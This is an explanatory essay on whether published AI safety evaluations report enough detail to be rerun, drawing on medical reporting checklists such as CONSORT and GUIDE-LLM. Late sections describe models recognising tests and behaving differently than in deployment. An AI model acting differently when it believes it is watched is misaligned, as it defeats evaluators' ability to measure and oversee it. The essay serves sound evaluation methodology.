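# Checking whether published AI safety evaluations report enough detail to be rerun

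## What rerunning a safety evaluation requires

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous or unwanted, such as explaining how to make a weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers run these tests and publish the results. Rerunning an evaluation means repeating it from its published description and materials, on the same model where it is still available. This is possible only if the published account gives enough detail. Clinical trials pose the same problem, and since the 1990s medical researchers have drawn up reporting checklists, which list the details that each type of study should include, and scored published studies against them. Researchers have begun to do the same for AI evaluations. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards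 agency NIST described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a team wants to know how often a chat model refuses harmful requests. The team writes 200 of these requests, such as one for a phishing email or a poison recipe, sends each to the model, and has a second model judge whether the reply is a refusal or harmful help. The model refuses 188 times, and the team publishes a score of 94%. This example is invented, but claims like it are common. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to a large machine-learning conference, also uses a 94% refusal rate to illustrate a safety claim.

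A second team that wants to rerun the test needs to know seven things about it.

The first is the model version: the exact, usually dated, identifier of the model, as opposed to its product name. Developers often replace the model behind a product name. The company serving the model matters too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* guide to automated evaluations, warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them allows shorter inputs. (The network has ten members, among them the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. Its guide mostly concerns tests of capability and leaves refusal testing out of scope, but a refusal test has the same parts.)

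Rerunning the evaluation also requires the system prompt, the standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. A line in it such as "decline anything illegal" may be enough to raise the score. The rerun must also use the same items, here the 200 requests, in their exact wording.

Sampling settings control how the model generates its output. They include the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each word is, the maximum reply length, the amount of reasoning the model does before answering, and the number of runs. Fixing all of these settings does not guarantee identical replies. The International Network notes that replies vary somewhat even at a temperature of zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests.

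A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The example has none, and the paper should state that, because a chat model with a web browser is a different system from the chat model alone.

The grader decides whether each reply counts as a refusal. In the example it is a second model, so it has its own version, prompt and sampling settings. Its instructions also have to cover borderline cases, such as a reply that opens with an apology and then gives half the recipe.

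Finally, a rerun needs the rule that turns the judgements into one score. With one reply per request, the team divides the number of refusals by 200. With five, it has to choose how to combine them, and the same model behaviour can produce very different scores. Suppose every request has a 6% chance of drawing harmful help each time the team sends it. Averaged over all replies, the expected failure rate is 6%. If the team counts a request as failed when any of its five replies is harmful, the expected rate is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. If it counts a request as failed only when most of the five are harmful, the expected rate is about 0.2%.

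*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free framework, divides an evaluation into a dataset (the items), a solver (everything from the prompt to the final output, including any scaffold) and a scorer (the grader). The user names the model separately when starting the run, so a team can publish its whole Inspect script and still leave out which model it tested. One of the sample commands in the documentation uses a model name ending in "latest", which would not identify the original model for a rerun a year later.

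Most published lists of what a rerun needs have fewer than seven items. For a refusal rate, Vishwarupe and colleagues require the prompt set, the judging protocol, the version identifier and the scoring rubric, and they judge that authors typically withhold the prompts and omit the instructions to raters. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for annotating collected evaluation results, requires much less. It flags a result as a reproducibility gap if the record lacks the temperature or the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For tests of agents, it also checks for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The record already identifies the model, benchmark and metric, and a separate signal covers completeness, but a result could still pass the reproducibility check without a recorded system prompt.

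### Where the results appear and who relies on them

Many results appear in model reports, also called model cards or system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model and its tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) report in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for these documents, that several leading companies and government AI institutes regularly publish dangerous-capability results in them and cite the results to support claims about a model's level of risk. Other results appear in academic papers or in separate reports by outside evaluators. One model can have all of these. Vishwarupe and colleagues list a technical report and a risk assessment from Anthropic for its Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, plus independent evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS.

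Developers are among the main users of safety evaluations. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company will manage severe risks from its most capable models, and Vishwarupe and colleagues write that companies use many of the safety claims in them to justify releases. Regulators also use evaluations, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. NIST also lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who build models into products as audiences. Hardly any of these readers will rerun a test themselves, so they depend on other specialists being able to do it.

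### Rerunning, replicating and reproducing

People use "reproduce" and "replicate" for several different activities, and for the 200-request test these come apart quite sharply.

A second team could reproduce the analysis by recomputing the score from the 200 saved replies, or from just the grader's 200 judgements. This needs no access to the model and can uncover a dropped item or an arithmetic error. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) releases the prompts, replies, scores and judge feedback for each item, so anyone can recompute every rate. In the same paper, judge models from four providers scored identical saved replies, so any disagreement in the scores comes from the judges.

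The second team could instead send the same 200 requests to the same model version, under the same settings, and apply the same grader and rule. This is a rerun, which produces new replies and requires all seven parts and a model that still exists. *AgentStripes* (2026), a rating scheme for AI agents, makes the same distinction. Anyone with the stored report can reproduce a result, but reproducing the model's behaviour may be impossible once a provider has changed or retired the model while keeping its name.

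Finally, the second team could replicate the finding with new materials by writing 200 harmful requests of its own, picking its own grader, and checking whether the model still refuses about as often. This needs the least detail from the original report, since a clear description of the claim and the kind of request may be enough.

Scores also usually vary less between reruns than between replications, which use new requests. If a model always refused the same 188 of 200 requests and always helped with the other 12, every rerun would give exactly 94%, and a score of 91% would mean that some setting or the model had changed. With new requests, 91% would be unremarkable, because the 95% confidence interval around 188 out of 200 runs from about 90% to 96.5%. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* explains such an interval as the range of scores to expect from a different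 set of similar questions. Real models sometimes refuse and sometimes help with the same request, so their rerun scores vary too.

The standard definitions match neither these three activities nor each other. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies of the same question, "each of which has obtained its own data". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, distinguishes the terms by whose artifacts, meaning code and other materials, an independent group uses. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the group has reproduced a computational result if it obtained the result with the authors'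 own artifacts, and replicated it if it developed its artifacts completely independently.

The National Academies look at whether the data are new, while the ACM looks at whether the materials are new. A rerun uses the original materials to produce new data.

| Activity | What the second team uses | National Academies | ACM, since 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing the analysis | Saved replies or judgements | Reproducibility | Reproduced |
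| Rerunning the evaluation | Original requests, settings, grader and model; new replies | Replicability | Reproduced |
| Replicating the finding | New requests, new grader, new replies | Replicability | Replicated |

The middle row is debatable. If anyone can download a model's weights and run them on fixed hardware, the model can reasonably be treated as code. Running it again is then a computation and falls under the National Academies' "reproducibility". But the National Academies expect near bitwise agreement from many such computations, and a chat model behind a company's servers does not provide it. Its replies look more like freshly collected data.

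Until 2020 the ACM used "replicated" and "reproduced" the other way round, and it did not change the badges it had already issued, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means what "reproduced" means now. Barba (2018) catalogued usage across many fields and found groups using the terms "in utter contradiction with each other".

### Reporting, conduct and validity

For any result, the National Academies ask whether the authors have presented the data and analysis clearly enough for others to check them. This question is about reporting, and it is easy to confuse with whether the authors carried out the study properly (conduct) and whether the study measures what they claim it measures (validity).

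The team in the example might have repeatedly adjusted the system prompt, using the same 200 requests, until the refusal rate looked good. The International Network counts tuning on the items that produce the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability on a test. If the team describes the tuning, its reporting is good even though its conduct was poor.

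For validity, the AAIMES Network distinguishes between whether the metric captures the intended concept and whether the test reflects the conditions of real use. Suppose all 200 requests were as crude as "tell me how to build a bomb", and the grader were a short program that counted any reply containing "I can't" as a refusal. If the requests, the program and every setting were published, anybody could rerun the test and get the same score, but they would learn very little about how the model responds to more carefully worded requests. Better tests are also sometimes reported in too little detail to rerun. A team might write varied requests in ten languages and have people check the grader's judgements, then describe the evaluation in one sentence of a model report.

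McCaslin and colleagues separate reporting from evaluation method, and their standard covers only the quality of reporting. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider a claim that nobody can reproduce a failure of evaluation method, because reproduction is how a field finds and corrects distorted measurements. This seems right for distortions that a second team can see or vary, like the keyword grader, but less convincing for distortions that recur in every rerun. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from deployment and behave differently in each. A model that refuses because it has recognised a test will presumably recognise the rerun too, and the second team will get the same misleading result.

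### Reporting checklists

Checklists deal only with the reporting question. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* describes them as tools for health researchers writing up a specific type of research. Each lists the minimum information readers need and explains how its developers arrived at the list. The model case is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, which covers trials that assign patients to treatments at random. It first appeared in 1996, and its latest revision is from 2025. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, surveyed 317 people about the revision, mostly methodologists, reviewers and trial investigators, and then settled the wording with a panel of 30 experts. The revised checklist has 30 items, which ask authors to state, for example, who was eligible, how they generated the random sequence, what they changed after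 the trial began, and what the treatment was, "with sufficient details to allow replication". Hopewell and colleagues add that CONSORT "is not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument", and a badly designed trial can satisfy every item. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, object even to using the bare checklists to score how well a paper reports its study, because the developers wrote the items as guidance for authors and, with rare exceptions, never tested them as a measuring instrument.

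## How systematic reviews score studies against a checklist

Medical researchers still score papers against reporting checklists, despite Logullo and colleagues' objection. They usually do this in a systematic review, in which a team searches for every published study of a given kind, selects studies by fixed rules and extracts the same information from each. Most systematic reviews extract results, such as how well a drug worked, but in a review of reporting, the team records whether each paper contains each checklist item.

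Two of these reviews are useful to compare because they scored different trials against the same checklist, the 2010 edition of CONSORT, which preceded the revision by Hopewell and colleagues. That edition has 25 items, 12 of them in two parts, so there are 37 things to score. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* (Grüßer, Eißing and colleagues, 2023) scored 127 trials from the first year of publications on COVID-19. *A Critical Appraisal of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Zambonin Mazzoleni, Bergna and colleagues, 2024) scored 131 trials of osteopathic manipulation.

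### What the checklists cover

STROBE is the equivalent of CONSORT for studies that observe people without assigning them a treatment. *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* (von Elm, Altman and colleagues, 2007) introduced it. It has 22 items, 18 of which are the same for all three designs it covers: cohort studies, which follow people over time; case-control studies, which compare people with a disease to people without it; and cross-sectional studies, which measure everyone at one point in time.

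TIDieR, the Template for Intervention Description and Replication, covers only the treatment. In *Better reporting of interventions* (2014), Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues wrote its 12 items because authors were giving too little detail under CONSORT's single item on interventions. In psychology, the American Psychological Association's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020) include a general table for any quantitative study that collects new data.

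| Checklist | Participants | Design and procedure | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CONSORT 2025 | Eligibility criteria; losses and exclusions in each group, with reasons | Type of trial; who generated the random sequence, and how | Number analysed for each outcome; handling of missing data |
| STROBE | Eligibility criteria; sources and methods of selection | Key elements of the design; locations and dates | Source and method of measurement for each variable |
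| TIDieR | None, though it covers the background of the people giving the treatment | Materials, procedures, place, dose and schedule | How closely delivery matched the plan |
| APA | Demographic characteristics; share of the people approached who took part | Who knew which condition each participant was in; intended and achieved sample size | Amount of missing data; agreement between raters |

Some of these items require more detail than they appear to. The APA table asks animal researchers for the strain number and supplier as well as the species. Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues (2007), in the STROBE companion paper *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, discuss case-control studies that match each patient to someone of similar age. If a study reports only that it matched within five years, the match for a 54-year-old might be anyone from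 49 to 59, or only someone in a 50-to-54 age band. Other details can safely be left out. Hoffmann and colleagues give the example of a drug capsule's colour, which probably doesn't affect whether the drug works.

### Protocol, search and selection

A review team starts by writing a protocol that sets out the question, the search, the inclusion rules and the scoring method. Registering the protocol publicly makes it harder to change the rules after seeing which papers would fail. Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues registered theirs on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research plans. Grüßer and colleagues did not publish a protocol.

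The reviewers then search for studies. Grüßer and colleagues searched one database, PubMed, and found 7,323 records. One author screened the titles and abstracts, which left 304 randomised trials. The team then removed 177 that were off topic (on vaccines, for instance), not in English, or only brief preliminary reports. Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues searched four databases and had two people screen the records independently.

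A search can miss the papers that would score worst. Grüßer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have excluded trials reported so poorly that nobody could tell they were randomised. Even among the trials they kept, only 76% had "randomized" in the title. Reviews like this one therefore probably make reporting look somewhat better than it is.

The inclusion rules must also define what counts as one study and where raters may look for information. Shaikh, Lyle and colleagues (2024), in *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion*, kept only the first paper from each trial to avoid counting the same infants twice. Grüßer and colleagues accepted information in a supplement only if the paper pointed to it specifically, and they ignored trial protocols. Stevely, Dimairo and colleagues (2015), in *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010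 Statement*, scored 68 group sequential trials, in which researchers analyse the data at planned points and may stop early. They used protocols and earlier publications where they could get them, so the same paper could pass an item under their rules and fail it under Grüßer and colleagues' rules.

### Turning items into questions

Many checklist items cover several details, so the team has to decide what a paper must contain to pass each item before scoring it. The team usually starts with the long explanatory paper that accompanies the checklist. For the current edition of CONSORT, this is *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives the reasoning behind each item and published examples of good reporting.

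Grüßer and colleagues wrote a requirement for each item in advance and scored each item as complete or incomplete. A paper passed the eligibility item only if it gave the inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria and recruitment method. After the first 30 papers, the three assessors went through the scoring sheet together and reworded the items they might misread.

These decision rules greatly affect the results. Among the COVID-19 trials, 98% gave eligibility criteria but only 28% gave the method of recruitment, so 28% passed the item. Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues scored the same item and passed 95% of their trials. Nearly all of that gap comes from the extra requirement to report the recruitment method. The gap is even bigger for the item on abstracts. Grüßer and colleagues split it into nine requirements, and 3% of trials met all nine, while 99% passed in the osteopathy review.

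Some teams give partial credit instead. Stevely and colleagues rated each item as absent, partially complete or totally complete, with separate codes for items that did not apply and for information they could not access. The median trial reported 26 of the 37 items (70%) completely, or 30 (81%) if partial reporting counts. *Effectiveness, acceptability, and completeness of intervention reporting of psychological interventions*, a review on dementia, gave each TIDieR item 0, 1 or 2 points, and the average intervention scored 15.3 out of 24.

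Another option is to break an item into smaller questions. *Self-management interventions for skin care in people with a spinal cord injury* splits the TIDieR item "when and how much" into three questions, covering the number of sessions, their schedule and their length. Raters can still answer yes or no, and readers can see which part is missing. But if the team adds up all the answers, the original item counts three times.

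### Two raters and Cohen's kappa

A written rule still leaves room for judgement, so ideally two people score every paper without seeing each other's answers. They then compare scores and discuss disagreements, and a third person decides any they cannot resolve. Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues worked this way, after six hours of joint training and a trial run on ten papers in which the raters agreed completely. Grüßer and colleagues used a less laborious method, in which one author scored all 127 papers, three authors settled the uncertain cases together, and two of them cross-checked a random sample of 26.

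The simplest measure of agreement is the share of judgements on which the raters gave the same answer. This flatters them, because two people answering at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters check whether each of 40 papers states how the researchers recruited participants.

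| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: yes | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Rater A: no | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

The two raters agree on 18 + 12 = 30 papers, so observed agreement is 30/40 = 0.75. Rater A answers yes 60% of the time and rater B 55% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the papers and both would say no on 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.24/0.49 ≈ 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these raters are about halfway between the two. Since they disagree on a quarter of the papers, the team should probably rewrite the rule before going on.

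Grüßer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.914 for the papers they cross-checked. Trials in their review satisfied about half of the items, so raters would agree by chance about 50% of the time. At that rate, a kappa of 0.914 means the raters gave the same answer roughly 96% of the time.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every paper passes an item. If both raters say yes to 38 of the 40 papers and each says no to a different one of the other two, they agree 95% of the time. But each says yes so often that chance agreement is 95.1%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Nearly every paper passes several of the checklist items, so raw agreement is worth reporting next to kappa.

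A high kappa also doesn't mean that the rule is good. Two raters could apply either of the rules for abstracts very consistently, but a team using one rule would report 3% and a team using the other would report 99%.

### Adherence, and items that do not apply

The final scores form a grid with a row for each paper and a column for each item. A paper's adherence is the number of items it satisfies divided by the number that apply to it. An item's adherence is the number of papers that satisfy it divided by the number of papers to which it applies.

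Mean adherence per paper was 52.4% for the COVID-19 trials, ranging from 8.6% (3 of 35 applicable items) to 86.1% (31 of 36). For the osteopathy trials, the mean was 57% and the range was 18% to 97%. Both teams weighted every item equally, a choice that critics of summary scores dispute.

Some items clearly don't apply to some papers. For trials in which everyone knew who was getting which treatment, Grüßer and colleagues dropped the item on how the treatments were made to look alike. Items about things that may not have happened, such as a change to the methods after the trial began, are harder to score. If a paper doesn't mention a change, there may have been none, or the authors may have left it out.

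The two reviews scored missing details differently. On six items, including interim analyses (looks at the data before the trial ends) and changes to the methods, Grüßer and colleagues counted a missing detail as a failure. If a trial had not deviated from its protocol, its report had to state that. Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues marked an item as not applicable if they judged that the authors had good reason to leave it out, and excluded that trial from the item's denominator. For interim analyses, this excluded 127 of the 131 trials. The other four all passed, so the item scored 100%, tied for the highest on the checklist, compared with 35% in Grüßer and colleagues' COVID-19 review.

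This choice is enough to reverse the order of the two reviews. Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues published the number of non-applicable trials for every item, so the score can be recalculated. Their osteopathy trials satisfied about 2,160 of 3,785 applicable items, or 57%. If unreported items counted as failures for the same six items as in the COVID-19 review, there would be 642 more failures and adherence would drop to about 49%, below that of the COVID-19 trials.

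The stricter rule seems better for changes to the methods, because a reader who finds nothing about them can't tell whether there were any. It is harsher for additional analyses, because a paper that mentions none most likely had none. Stevely and colleagues took a third approach and recorded when they could not tell. Because they lacked protocols, they could not assess changes to the methods in half of their trials, or changes to the outcomes in two thirds.

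Some reviews mix the two approaches. *High intensity interval training for Parkinson's disease* marks many cells "NA" in its TIDieR table of ten studies but gives the totals out of 12. One study scored 6, but only eight items applied to it, so its adherence is 50% if all 12 items count and 75% if only the applicable ones do. The item on modifications applied to none of the ten studies, so the three with the top score of 11 had reported every item that applied to them.

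### Aims and procedures

Since the totals depend so much on the scoring rules, the results for single items are usually more informative.

| CONSORT 2010 item | COVID-19 trials | Osteopathy trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives or hypotheses | 94.5% | 100% |
| Method of generating the random sequence | 49.6% | 73% |
| Concealing the next assignment from the people enrolling participants | 40.9% | 18% |
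| Who generated the sequence, enrolled participants and assigned them | 3.1% | 10% |
| Where to find the full protocol | 52.0% | 4% |

In both reviews, almost every paper stated its aims, but far fewer explained how the researchers carried out the randomisation. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a paper can state its aims in one sentence, while the checklist item on who carried out the randomisation has three parts. But the rates are low even when the parts are scored separately. In the COVID-19 trials, 26% of papers reported who generated the random sequence, 18% who assigned the treatments and 16% who enrolled the patients.

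All 120 of the newborn trials that Shaikh and colleagues reviewed reported how many infants were assigned to a treatment and how many were analysed. Only 76% reported how many were eligible, and 62% how many were screened. 55% accounted for every infant from screening to analysis, including why eligible infants were left out. Without the screening and eligibility numbers, a reader can't tell how selective a trial was. In the trials that did report them, fewer than half of the eligible infants were included in the results.

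Reports of treatments leave out the most detail when the treatment is not a drug. Every COVID-19 drug trial named the drug, and 99% gave the dose. In *Reporting Completeness of Usual Care Comparator Groups in Exercise‐Based Trials*, a review on knee osteoarthritis, all the trials named the exercise programme, but only 48% described the procedures and 1.5% reported whether the sessions went as planned. Only 13% described the procedures for the usual care that the comparison groups received. Some non-drug treatments are described more fully. *Completeness of Telehealth Interventions Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials* covers 38 trials of remote support for people caring for someone with dementia. Nearly all the papers described materials and procedures, but only seven gave the type of place where the support happened, and none satisfied every checklist item.

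Ndounga Diakou, Ntoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Avoidable waste related to inadequate methods and incomplete reporting of interventions*, applied a stricter test to 121 trials in sub-Saharan Africa, checking whether each paper reported every applicable detail of the treatment. The required details depended on the type of treatment, so a drug trial had to report the dose and a surgical trial the anaesthesia. The descriptions were complete in 60% of the papers (68% of those on drugs and nutritional supplements, and 46% of the rest). That is a share of papers, so it isn't comparable with the 52.4% and 57% above, which are average shares of items. A paper that omitted one of ten details would count as incomplete under this test but score 90% on the earlier measures.

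The team then emailed the 48 incomplete papers' authors and sent a reminder after a month. They obtained more information for 11 papers, which raised the share of complete descriptions from 60% to 69%. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study of 137 non-drug treatments in which contacting authors helped more, raising the share with an adequate description from 39% to 59%. They add that almost no clinicians and few researchers have time to do this.

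The missing information often does exist, then, at least for a while. A failed item also doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers skipped that step. Grüßer and colleagues cite evidence that trial authors often used safeguards against bias that they never mentioned in the paper, which makes it harder to compare reporting with conduct. When Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues rated the same osteopathy trials for risk of bias, those with a low risk from randomisation had 69% adherence, against 45% for those with a high risk. Some of this association was bound to appear because the raters had to judge the randomisation from what the paper said about it, though careful researchers may well also write fuller papers.

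## Which checklist items carry over when the participant is a model

Medical checklists are written for studies of people. Most of their items still make sense when the participant is a model, though some need adapting and a few don't apply. Safety evaluations also need items that no checklist for human studies contains.

The closest existing checklist is GUIDE-LLM, introduced in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026). It covers research that uses large language models as tools, for instance to label survey answers, and research that studies the models themselves. The table matches items for human studies to the details of a safety evaluation. The last column gives their status in the GUIDE-LLM template.

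| Study of people | Safety evaluation | GUIDE-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility and demographics | Which model, its exact version, and why the team chose it | Version required; reason for the choice optional |
| Intervention | System prompt, other prompts, tools and scaffold | Required |
| Setting | Website, programming interface or local copy | Required |
| Sample size | Number of test items, and number of runs on each | Runs only |
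| Dropout | Refusals, timeouts and discarded outputs | Partly, under post-processing |
| Outcome assessors | Graders, their instructions and their agreement | Required |
| Blinding of assessors | Whether graders knew which model had answered | No item |
| Blinding of participants | Whether the model could tell that it was in a test | No item |
| Consent | Lapses for the model | Required for people whose data the model receives |
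| No counterpart | Temperature, token limit and other sampling settings | Required |
| No counterpart | Whether the model trained on the test items | Optional |

A token limit is a little like the time limit in an exam, but the temperature setting has no human equivalent. Researchers can ask human participants whether they have seen a test before, but outsiders usually can't find out whether a model has. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that developers typically hide the training data and that tests for memorised material are often imperfect.

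### Sample size, dropout and blinding

A trial's sample size is the number of people, but an evaluation has two sample sizes, the number of test items and the number of responses, because a team can send each item to the model several times. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the number of independent responses, but that number alone can mislead. If the model in the earlier example answers each of the 200 harmful requests five times, always refusing the same 188 and always helping with the other 12, the extra replies add no information about how it would treat other requests. The 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate still runs from about 90% to 96.5%. A reader who saw only "1,000 responses" and treated them as independent would calculate a narrower interval, from about 92% to 95%.

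Dropout is harder to translate. A model can't leave a study, but some of its outputs are left out of the score. Suppose a team tests knowledge of chemical weapons with 200 questions, and the model refuses 50, answers 150 and gets 90 right. It scores 45% if refusals count as wrong and 60% if the team drops them. In a test of refusals, those 50 refusals would be the result. The report has to give the number of refusals and the rule for handling them, just as CONSORT requires the number of people lost from each group.

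In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, which is not a safety evaluation, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave ten models tasks from a human psychology experiment. The tasks asked how it would feel to win or lose various sums of money and which gambles the model would take. They report that 33 ratings and 39 choices are missing from the main data because a call to a model failed or their software couldn't read the answer. They did not keep the unusable replies, so nobody can check whether some were refusals.

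The same study shows why a report should describe a grader even when it is a short program. Marks and Vollberg's program took the last number in a reply as the model's rating. One model, Grok 4.3, sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the program recorded a number from the explanation. The researchers caught this by rechecking the stored replies.

Blinding graders is easier when the participant is a model than in most trials, because a team can delete the model's name from each reply before anyone scores it. This matters when a company's own staff are grading its new model against a competitor's. *GUIDE-LLM* has no item on blinding, although its template includes a question about how independently human reviewers worked. Developers of future checklists could easily add one. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which tested health advice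 from five chatbots, recommends blinded evaluation where feasible.

### How far a model resembles a participant

Researchers don't agree on what the participant is in a study of a model. Marks and Vollberg ran each model 30 times per condition, with a different random seed each time, and called each run an "LLM-participant". In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, the chatbot is the exposure, the epidemiological term for the equivalent of a treatment in a trial. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* covers six primary studies of chatbots, and in five of them the study population was a set of questions or clinical scenarios.

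Treating the test items as the population seems right for the statistics of a safety evaluation, because the team's 200 requests represent a much larger set of possible requests, whereas nobody chose the model at random. Eligibility criteria therefore apply to the items as well as the model, and a report should state how the team wrote or selected its requests and which ones it discarded.

Repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a sample of people, who differ in age, education and much else. The runs share the same weights, and in Marks and Vollberg's study each model's thirty runs differed only in the random choice of stimuli and words. Eight of the nine models in their main batch rated gains as more intense than equal losses, each with p < 0.001, and the ninth had mixed results. This is strong evidence about each of those models under those prompts. But for the broader claim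 that language models do this, the sample is nine models from six companies, not 270 runs.

A big advantage of testing models instead of people is that researchers can question them again from the same starting state. Trials assign people to groups at random and check that the groups are similar because the same person can't both take a drug and go without it. A model can go through every condition without remembering the others, and Marks and Vollberg used the same seeds to give every model the same stimuli. CONSORT's items on generating and concealing the random sequence, which the COVID-19 and osteopathy trials often failed, mostly don't apply to this kind of test.

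In their place, the report needs to state what the model had already seen when it answered each question. Marks and Vollberg tested the effect of this on two models. When each sum of money came in its own prompt, the ratings were close to a step, with even small sums getting strong reactions. When all the sums came in one list, the ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. The list also changed the format of the answers, but the ratings still shifted partially in the same direction when the researchers kept the format and only showed the model its earlier ratings. Similarly, sending 200 harmful requests in one long conversation could give a different refusal rate from sending each in a separate conversation. *GUIDE-LLM* has one item on whether the researchers used a continuing chat or separate calls and another on memory that persists between sessions.

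The original model may also become unavailable. Marks and Vollberg wanted to include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had not been through the usual training to follow instructions, but the provider withdrew it before their main data collection. They had to use older data from prompts that lacked some spaces and did not state the odds of winning. Providers can also change a model without withdrawing it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises authors to report the exact dates of use and any changes the vendor announced, keep transcripts where possible, and disclose when the vendor does not guarantee a stable version.

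### Models that recognise a test

People often behave differently when they know someone is observing them, and the International AI Safety Report concluded that current models do too. The closest checklist item for human studies is participant blinding, which usually hides only which treatment people are getting, because they have normally consented to the trial and know they are in a study. Nobody needs a model's consent, so a team can try to hide the whole test from it.

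A report can state whether the study tried to keep the model from knowing it was being studied. Marks and Vollberg's system prompt told each model that it was a participant in a decision-making study. Telling the models this does little harm when the aim is to compare them with people who also knew they were in a study, but it could make the result meaningless in a test of whether a model would deceive its user.

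*GUIDE-LLM* has no item, required or optional, on whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The closest is an optional item on whether the model might perform differently across groups, languages or contexts. A useful item on test recognition would have authors report whether any prompt mentioned a test, whether they searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, how many runs contained such remarks, and whether those runs scored differently. Even a complete answer would leave some doubt, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

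### How experts chose the GUIDE-LLM items

Feuerriegel and colleagues built the checklist with a Delphi survey, in which experts judge a list of proposals over several rounds. A core team of ten drafted 29 items from earlier studies, methods papers and existing checklists. In the first round, in autumn 2025, 68 experts rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). The team dropped environmental impact, the only item with a negative average (−0.5), and merged overlapping items, leaving 22.

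In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item. This panel included the original 68 experts and 12 more whom the team had recruited mainly to widen it beyond North America and Europe. An item needed more than two thirds of the votes to be included, and fourteen items passed.

| Item | Votes to include | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model name and exact version | 100% | Required |
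| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Required |
| Configuration, such as temperature and number of runs | 93.8% | Required |
| System-wide instructions | 87.5% | Required |
| Human validation of outputs | 85.0% | Required |
| Code for calling the model | 85.0% | Required |
| Persistent memory | 78.8% | Required |
| Post-processing of outputs | 77.5% | Required |
| Conversation transcripts | 66.2% | Optional |
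| Risk of bias in the model's behaviour | 60.0% | Optional |
| Leakage of test material into training data | 56.2% | Optional |
| Reason for choosing the model | 53.8% | Optional |
| Reasoning behind the prompt design | 36.2% | Optional |

The other six required items cover what the researchers used the model for, how they accessed it, any customisation (including tools and agent software), how much humans oversaw it, the handling of personal data, and competing interests.

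The item on transcripts received 53 of 80 votes (66.2%), one short of the 54 it needed to pass. In the first round, transcripts and training-data leakage had both received positive average scores, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. Several experts told the team informally that they still considered the rejected items important but had voted for ones that apply to almost any study. The team kept all eight rejected items as optional in the online version.

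That reasoning works for behavioural science as a whole, where a model might only be sorting survey answers, but it is less convincing for safety evaluations. If a model trained on the questions in a dangerous-capability test, its score may overstate what it can do, so readers need to know whether anyone checked for this leakage. Without transcripts, a second team can't reproduce the analysis. The optional transcript item is mainly for studies in which people talk to a model. The template also mentions logs and transcripts under the required item on code, but a team could satisfy that item by sharing only its scripts. A version of *GUIDE-LLM* for safety evaluations should probably require both transcripts and a statement on leakage, with an exception for transcripts too dangerous to publish.

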